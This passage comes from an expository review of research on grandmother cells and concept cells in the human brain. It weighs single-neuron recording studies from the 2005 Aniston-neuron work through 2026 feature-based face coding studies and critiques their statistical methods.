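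On this view, a neuron can respond to a second person and still stand for only one. Bowers gave the example of a model of reading in which each word has its own unit. The word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the one for "blue", but the "blue" unit still stands only for "blue". The Aniston neuron's response to Kudrow might be a partial activation like this. If so, it should be reliably weaker than the response to Aniston, and a neuron that fired equally strongly to two people would count against the theory.

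Bowers also told Zimmer that in a network-based account each neuron should respond to most or all faces, so a neuron that responds to one face in a hundred is surprising. Plaut and McClelland, who had helped develop such accounts, disagreed, arguing that their networks learn whatever code suits the task. Tasks in which similar inputs need different outputs, such as recognising faces, tend to produce sparse codes. If they are right, the 2005 results count against dense distributed codes but not sparse ones.

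Their other objection was that Bowers had not said what counts as "one thing". A particular piece of toast exists for one breakfast, so nobody's brain can have learned to dedicate a cell to it. A cell for toast in general would respond to all pieces alike, even when the difference between them matters. Bowers replied that a general cell is enough unless the person can tell one piece from another, and that neurons at earlier stages of vision can carry the details. This answers the objection about numbers but makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter who finds a neuron that fires to two things can always look for a broader category that includes both.

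In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), Quian Quiroga and Kreiman welcomed Bowers's effort to bring psychology and recordings together but disagreed with several of his claims. They argued that distributed codes and grandmother cells lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers would do better to measure how sparse a code is. They also doubted that the whole brain uses one code, because the evidence suggested distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. Their advice is sensible, but the 2014 analysis shows that a single average sparseness can hide two very different populations of neurons.

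### Rolls's case for graded responses

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has recorded from monkeys for decades, objects to treating responses as all or none. *Cortical coding* (Rolls, 2016) describes tests of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex with 23 faces and 45 other pictures. A typical neuron fires rapidly to a few faces, less to several more, and a little to many others. The weak responses carry information too. One neuron provided 2.2 bits of information about its best face, but picking out one face from 20 takes 4.3 bits, so the neuron could not identify that face alone. Rolls argues that a graded, distributed code stores more, is less disrupted by the loss of neurons, and lets the brain apply what it knows about one thing to similar things.

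His figures seem incompatible with those from the MTL. He reports an average sparseness of 0.65 for these neurons, or 0.33 after subtracting their firing rate when no picture is shown. A neuron that responded to only one of the 68 pictures would score 0.015. Waydo and colleagues compared their estimate with his 33% and called the human code much sparser.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Rolls squares a neuron's average firing rate and divides that by the average of the squared rates. A neuron that fires 10 spikes per second to one picture and none to 99 others scores 0.01. If it also fires one spike per second to each of the 99, the score rises to 0.60, although the neuron still responds ten times as strongly to the first picture as to any other. Subtracting a steady background of one spike per second would restore the 0.01, but small variations from picture to picture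 would remain. Magyar and Collins make this criticism and argue that Rolls's measure can mostly reflect the variation among weak responses.

Weak responses matter only if the neurons that receive the signals use them, and neither measure can show whether they do. Rolls's face data also come from a visual area that feeds into the MTL, and most researchers expect the code in that area to be more distributed than in the MTL. He found a sparseness of 0.34 in the monkey hippocampus, but for places around a room, not for individuals. He grants that he cannot rule out grandmother cells, since at least ten times as many neurons in the face study responded to none of the pictures as responded to any, but he says his studies have never found a neuron nearly as selective as a grandmother cell would be.

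### Disagreements about the word, and about the brain

Complete recordings would not settle some of these disputes, because they are about what to call a neuron and not how many people it responds to. Suppose a million neurons fire strongly to Aniston, weakly to Kudrow and not at all to anyone else. Bowers could call them grandmother cells, but someone who requires a grandmother cell to respond to only one person could not. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, goes further and treats concept cells and grandmother cells as the same thing. It argues that if a single cell's activity has a meaning, the cell cannot by definition be part of a population code. But an observer can learn something about who is in the picture from a neuron that responds to 50 people, and can use other neurons to narrow it down.

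Researchers also disagree about how many things the quietest neurons respond to, whether silent neurons take part in the code, and whether weak responses affect other neurons. These are questions about the brain that research could in principle answer.

Researchers could also find out whether the brain needs the most selective neurons to recognise things. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, call much of the argument over definitions hair-splitting. They accept that such cells may exist, but doubt that anyone needs them to recognise a grandmother. Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons recorded in a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and other things. A computer program used the neurons' firing to identify which kind of picture the monkey had seen, and was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things made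 no significant difference, but leaving out 49 less selective neurons made the program much less accurate. This suggests that the selective neurons aren't needed, though none of them responded to every tree, and a program may not use the neurons as the monkey's brain does.

Thomas and French also found no report of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise one familiar person and nobody else. This is limited evidence against neurons that each respond to a single person in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), because neighbouring neurons there can respond to unrelated people. An injury would destroy neurons for many people at once, even if each neuron responded to only one.

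## What later recordings found about concept cells, 2009 to 2026

A neuron may fire to fifty of the people a patient knows because the patient connects them in memory or because they look alike. The 2005 results could not rule out either explanation for most of the neurons, because only eight units responded to a written name as well as to pictures.

### Spoken names and the term "concept cell"

In 2009 Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried added spoken names to the tests. For each person or thing that had excited a unit, they presented three different pictures, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a later paper that argues for grandmother cells, quotes two of their cases. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Another, in the entorhinal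 cortex, responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein and to nothing else.

Visual features cannot explain a response to a spoken or written name, but they might explain why the Winfrey neuron also fired, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The two women share visual features such as skin tone. They also appeared together in the film *The Color Purple*, so the patient may have connected them for that reason instead.

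In a 2012 review, Quian Quiroga called such neurons "concept cells" and proposed that they are building blocks of memory. Some researchers use the term for any selective and invariant MTL neuron, while others also require a response to the name. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) sets out the current version of the proposal, in which a group of concept cells represents each person or place, and remembering an event activates the groups for everyone and everything involved. On this account, other parts of the cortex store details such as the colour of someone's coat, and the concept cells only point to those parts. When two people become connected in memory, their groups come to share some neurons.

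If this is right, a neuron that responds to several things should respond to related ones. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, found that such neurons typically did, whether relatedness was measured by the patients' ratings or by a web-based score. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a hippocampal neuron that fired to pictures of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* They report that the Aniston neuron, which responded to Lisa Kudrow, did not respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast, which counts against Connor's suggestion that it might respond to several characters in the show. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also cite a 2024 finding that a pronoun referring to a person reactivates hippocampal neurons selective for that person.

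### Learning a new pair

The proposal also predicts that a neuron should start responding to something new when the patient learns to connect it with something the neuron already responds to. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, tested this in 14 patients. They paired people with landmarks so that a neuron responded to one member of each pair but not the other, and made a composite picture of each person in front of the paired landmark. The patients saw the composites and the separate pictures several times, and had to learn which person had been at which landmark.

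In one patient, a hippocampal neuron fired 13.1 spikes per second in response to a picture of a relative and 3.6 in response to the Eiffel Tower, which was no more than its resting rate. The patient learned to associate the two after seeing a composite picture of them once, and the neuron then averaged 7.6 spikes per second in response to the tower alone. Of 613 units, 51 responded to one member of a pair before learning, and 21 of these began to respond to the other member too, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Hardly any of the 562 initially unresponsive units began to respond to a pair.

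The new response could mean that the neuron now responds to the tower directly, or that the tower reminds the patient of the relative and the neuron still responds only to the relative. A reminder takes time, so in the second case the neuron should fire later to the tower than to the relative. Ison and colleagues found similar timing in 13 of the 21 units and a later response to the new item in the other 8. They concluded that most of the neurons had changed what they respond to. However, "similar" meant that the difference was not statistically significant, and a statistical test can miss a short delay when responses vary from trial to trial. Some of the 13 units may therefore also have responded later to the new item.

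Visual resemblance cannot explain these changes, because a relative and the Eiffel Tower do not look alike. If the 13 neurons did change, they are also unlikely to be grandmother cells in the strict sense, since they began responding to a second thing after a few minutes of learning. The experiment lasted about half an hour, and the researchers could not follow the neurons long enough to see whether the change persisted.

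### One person in two stories

According to Quian Quiroga, when you remember meeting a friend in a café, the neurons for the friend and the neurons for the café fire together. Another possibility is conjunctive coding, in which some neurons respond to this friend in this café, but not to either alone. Conjunctive coding is common in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys, where neurons often change their firing when the setting or the task changes.

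In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) reported finding what they called episode-specific neurons. Their patients saw a picture of an animal with two other pictures, such as a famous face and a place, and imagined a vivid story connecting them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to remember the other two pictures. The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually fast both when a patient made up a particular story and when the patient remembered it. They found 136 such neurons among 585 in the hippocampus, and 38 among 216 in a second experiment with pairs of pictures.

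Each neuron could qualify on any of the stories, so many would have qualified by luck. With 20 stories and a 1% threshold, as many as 18% of neurons could have done so. But both totals were significantly higher than those from randomly shuffled data. To exclude ordinary concept cells, Kolibius and colleagues showed the patients in the second experiment each picture six more times on its own, and discarded stories containing a picture that excited the neuron when shown alone.

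Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients imagined and recalled each story only once, so it is unclear how reliable the responses are. They also object that a patient may have thought of the same additional thing while imagining the story and while recalling it. If a story about a tiger and a famous actor happened to involve a boat, a concept cell for boats would fire both times, and showing the tiger and the actor separately would not reveal this. Kolibius and colleagues defend the single trial because episodic memory is by definition memory of something that happened once, and each act of remembering may alter the memory. This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not answer the second objection. Kolibius and colleagues also found no significant difference between remembered and forgotten stories in the number of these neurons, after allowing for the smaller number of forgotten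 stories. If the neurons fire again even when the patient cannot remember the pictures, it is less clear that they store the memory.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, used a design that can distinguish neurons that represent a person from neurons that represent an episode. In each of 21 sessions with nine patients, they chose two people, at least one of whom had excited a neuron, and wrote two stories about each. In five sessions they used places instead. In one story, the patient is travelling at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the patient's colourful shirt. The patients went through all four stories 10 to 15 times and recalled them aloud after each round.

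Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about the same person. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during recall, when the patient was not looking at a picture of the person. Sixteen of these still responded differently to the two people, and none responded differently to the two stories.

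None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories while the patients were learning them. At a threshold of 1%, about seven should have done so by chance, so the test was probably stricter than its stated threshold and may have missed some weak effects.

Rey and colleagues therefore had good reason to also use a decoder, a program that predicts which story the patient is being told from the firing of all the units in a session. It identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for each. The story figure is less informative than it looks, because they grouped the first story about one person with the first story about the other, although the two had nothing in common. A better test is a decoder that chose among all four stories, which was right 39% of the time. A decoder that identified the person 84% of the time and then guessed between that person's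 two stories would be right 42% of the time, so this one seems to have had no information about which of the two was being told.

The patients saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, which may have made the responses more alike, but the recall results do not have this problem. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only four stories, and a neuron that fires for one episode in several hundred would probably not have fired during any of them. The experiment is strong evidence that concept cells respond to a person regardless of the story, but weaker evidence that the neurons Kolibius and colleagues described do not exist.

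### Concept cells during sleep

Rats have place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. During sleep, these cells fire again in the order the rat visited the locations, and many researchers think this helps store the memory. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, looked for something similar in 17 patients over 40 nights. Each evening's story had 6 to 12 pictures, chosen because they had excited neurons that morning. The patient learned the story, recalled the pictures in order six times, slept, and recalled them again the next morning.

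Niediek and colleagues followed 1,415 units through the night. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture in the story, and 314 responded to exactly one. Responding to only one picture is weak evidence of selectivity, because a neuron that responds to one in twenty of the things a patient knows would usually respond to no more than one of twelve pictures. Eighty-six of the 314 also responded to the written name, and the researchers call only these units concept cells.

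The concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it. In the hippocampus, this increase was larger for concept cells than for the selective units as a whole. So neurons that respond to a name seem to be more active when the patient merely thinks of the person or thing, as expected if they respond to meaning.

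The researchers tested whether concept cells were active together in slow-wave sleep, a deep stage of sleep, by counting each neuron's spikes in successive quarter-seconds and correlating the counts. The average correlation was 0.039 for pairs of hippocampal concept cells and 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The gap was wider during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus, when the averages were 0.182 and 0.040. These results come from only 14 pairs of concept cells (13 for the ripples), so they do not show that all 86 were reactivated together.

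It is also unclear whether the story caused the joint activity. Every picture that had excited a neuron went into the story, so there were no concept cells outside it for comparison. Niediek and colleagues compared how strongly pairs of selective hippocampal neurons fired together at different times. Pairs that fired together most during recall also tended to do so in slow-wave sleep (a significant correlation of 0.202). The correlation between recall and the period before the patient learned the story was slightly higher, at 0.220, but it was not significant because there were only about half as many pairs. Niediek and colleagues took the lack of significance as a sign that learning had made the difference, but some of these neurons may have been firing together all along.

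The neurons did not replay the story in order. In slow-wave sleep, 28 pairs of selective hippocampal neurons had a clear firing order. This matched the order of the story in 11 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance. A significant result required at least 20 matches, so the test could have missed a slight tendency to follow the story. Niediek and colleagues suggest that place cells fire in a pre-existing sequence that the rat's brain can assign to a new route. Concept cells already respond to particular people and things before the story begins, so the brain cannot reassign them in this way.

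The other 228 selective units did not meet the criterion for a response to the name, although in four sessions the researchers showed no names. A neuron that responds to a picture but not to the name may be responding to something visual.

### Neurons that respond to a visual region

Valdez and colleagues reported in 2015 that neurons in the MTL responded in a more distributed way when patients saw objects only a few times. Experiments on concept cells usually repeat each picture at least six times, so repetition may make the neurons more selective. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that concept cells respond the first time a picture appears in an experiment. This shows that some neurons are selective without repetition, but not that most are.

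Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a more detailed challenge in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*. They argue for feature-based coding, in which a neuron responds to several people because their faces share visual features. They measured how alike two faces are using an artificial neural network trained to recognise faces. The network processes a photograph in a series of layers, each with many simple units, and the activity of the units in one layer gives a list of numbers that describes the photograph. Two faces count as alike if their lists are similar.

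Cao and colleagues then reduced each list to two numbers, which gave each photograph a position on a map, using a method that keeps similar photographs close together. On maps made from the later layers, photographs of the same person lie close together, and so do photographs of people who look alike. On one map, men and women occupy different areas, and people with darker skin are in one corner. The network had no information about the people's lives or careers, and the researchers did not use recordings from the patients' neurons to make the maps.

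The researchers showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and analysed 1,577 neurons. To test a neuron, they marked its firing rate on the map at the point for each photograph, smoothed the result, and looked for a region with more firing than in 1,000 random shuffles. By their criteria, 155 neurons responded to particular people, 53 of them to one person and 102 to several. For 42 of the 102, all the people the neuron responded to were in a single region of the map.

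The best evidence that these responses are visual comes from tests with unfamiliar faces, because patients have no memories that connect people they have never seen. Cao and colleagues showed ten of the patients a new set of unfamiliar faces, some of which fell inside the regions they had already mapped for 26 neurons. On average, these neurons fired more to the new faces inside their region than to those outside it. The difference was small, but the researchers had set the regions beforehand, using other photographs. In another experiment, 61 of 658 neurons responded to a region of a map of computer-generated faces of people who don't exist.

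In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used a network trained to recognise objects and found the same kind of response to them. Of 874 neurons, 89 responded to a region of the map. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture of an indoor scene that was labelled "apple" but lay among the chairs on the map. Its response followed the picture's appearance rather than its label, although it may have been responding to the concept "room".

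An artificial network may not represent similarity between objects as the brain does. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, therefore built a map from brain activity. They recorded from visual areas that send signals to the MTL and modelled the response at each site as a weighted combination of the network's features. They used the main patterns in these weights as the map's dimensions, and found that MTL neurons responded to regions of this map as well. They note, however, that objects close together on it are alike in both appearance and meaning.

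### The reply from Arruda and Quian Quiroga

In May 2026 Arruda and Quian Quiroga published several objections to the face study. The first is that the patients saw each photograph only once. This is true, apart from occasional repeats that Cao and colleagues left out of the analysis. But the study used ten photographs of each celebrity, and the search for regions pooled all 500, so no result depended on a single trial.

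They also consider the threshold for a response too weak, describing it as two standard deviations above baseline, compared with five in 2005. In fact, a neuron's responses had to differ significantly between people, and its response to a particular person had to be two standard deviations above its average response to all 50. These criteria are still lenient. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would meet the first by chance, and only 155 met both, so a substantial share of the 155 may be false positives. False positives would not explain why neurons fired more to strangers' faces inside their regions.

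Cao and colleagues may also have excluded some of the most selective neurons, because they analysed only those that averaged more than 0.15 spikes per second. The Aniston neuron fired about 0.03 times per second at rest and about five times in response to each picture of her. If ten of 500 pictures had shown Aniston, with a new picture roughly every 1.6 seconds, the neuron would have averaged about 0.09 spikes per second, below the cutoff.

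Neurons that responded to several people in one region of the map took 264 milliseconds to respond, those that responded to people connected by meaning took 387, and those that responded to a single person took 438. One would expect this order if the brain processes appearance first and meaning later. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that responses at 438 milliseconds are too late to be part of visual perception and probably reflect memory. This objection is mistaken because that figure applies only to the neurons that responded to a single person.

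Their most important objection is that people who look alike are often connected in other ways, so a response that seems visual may depend on meaning. Cao and colleagues had asked five patients to rate how similar every pair of celebrities was in appearance and in meaning, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. But the overlap is smaller than their paper suggests. They state that 48 to 60% of the variation in one rating is independent of the other, apparently by subtracting the correlations for the patients and for a control group from 1. The correlations should be squared before they are subtracted, which gives roughly 73 to 84%.

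They could compare both kinds of likeness for 62 neurons that responded to several people. Visual likeness alone explained which people the neuron responded to in 16 cases, meaning alone in 6, both in 21, and neither in 19. The objection applies to the 21 but not to the 16, because the people those 16 responded to were less closely connected in meaning than other pairs. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also present a neuron that fired to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films and look nothing alike. This example is consistent with the view of Cao and colleagues, who agree that some neurons respond to people connected by meaning. Their face experiments did not include written names, so the results don't show how many of the neurons that respond to a visual region would also respond to a name.
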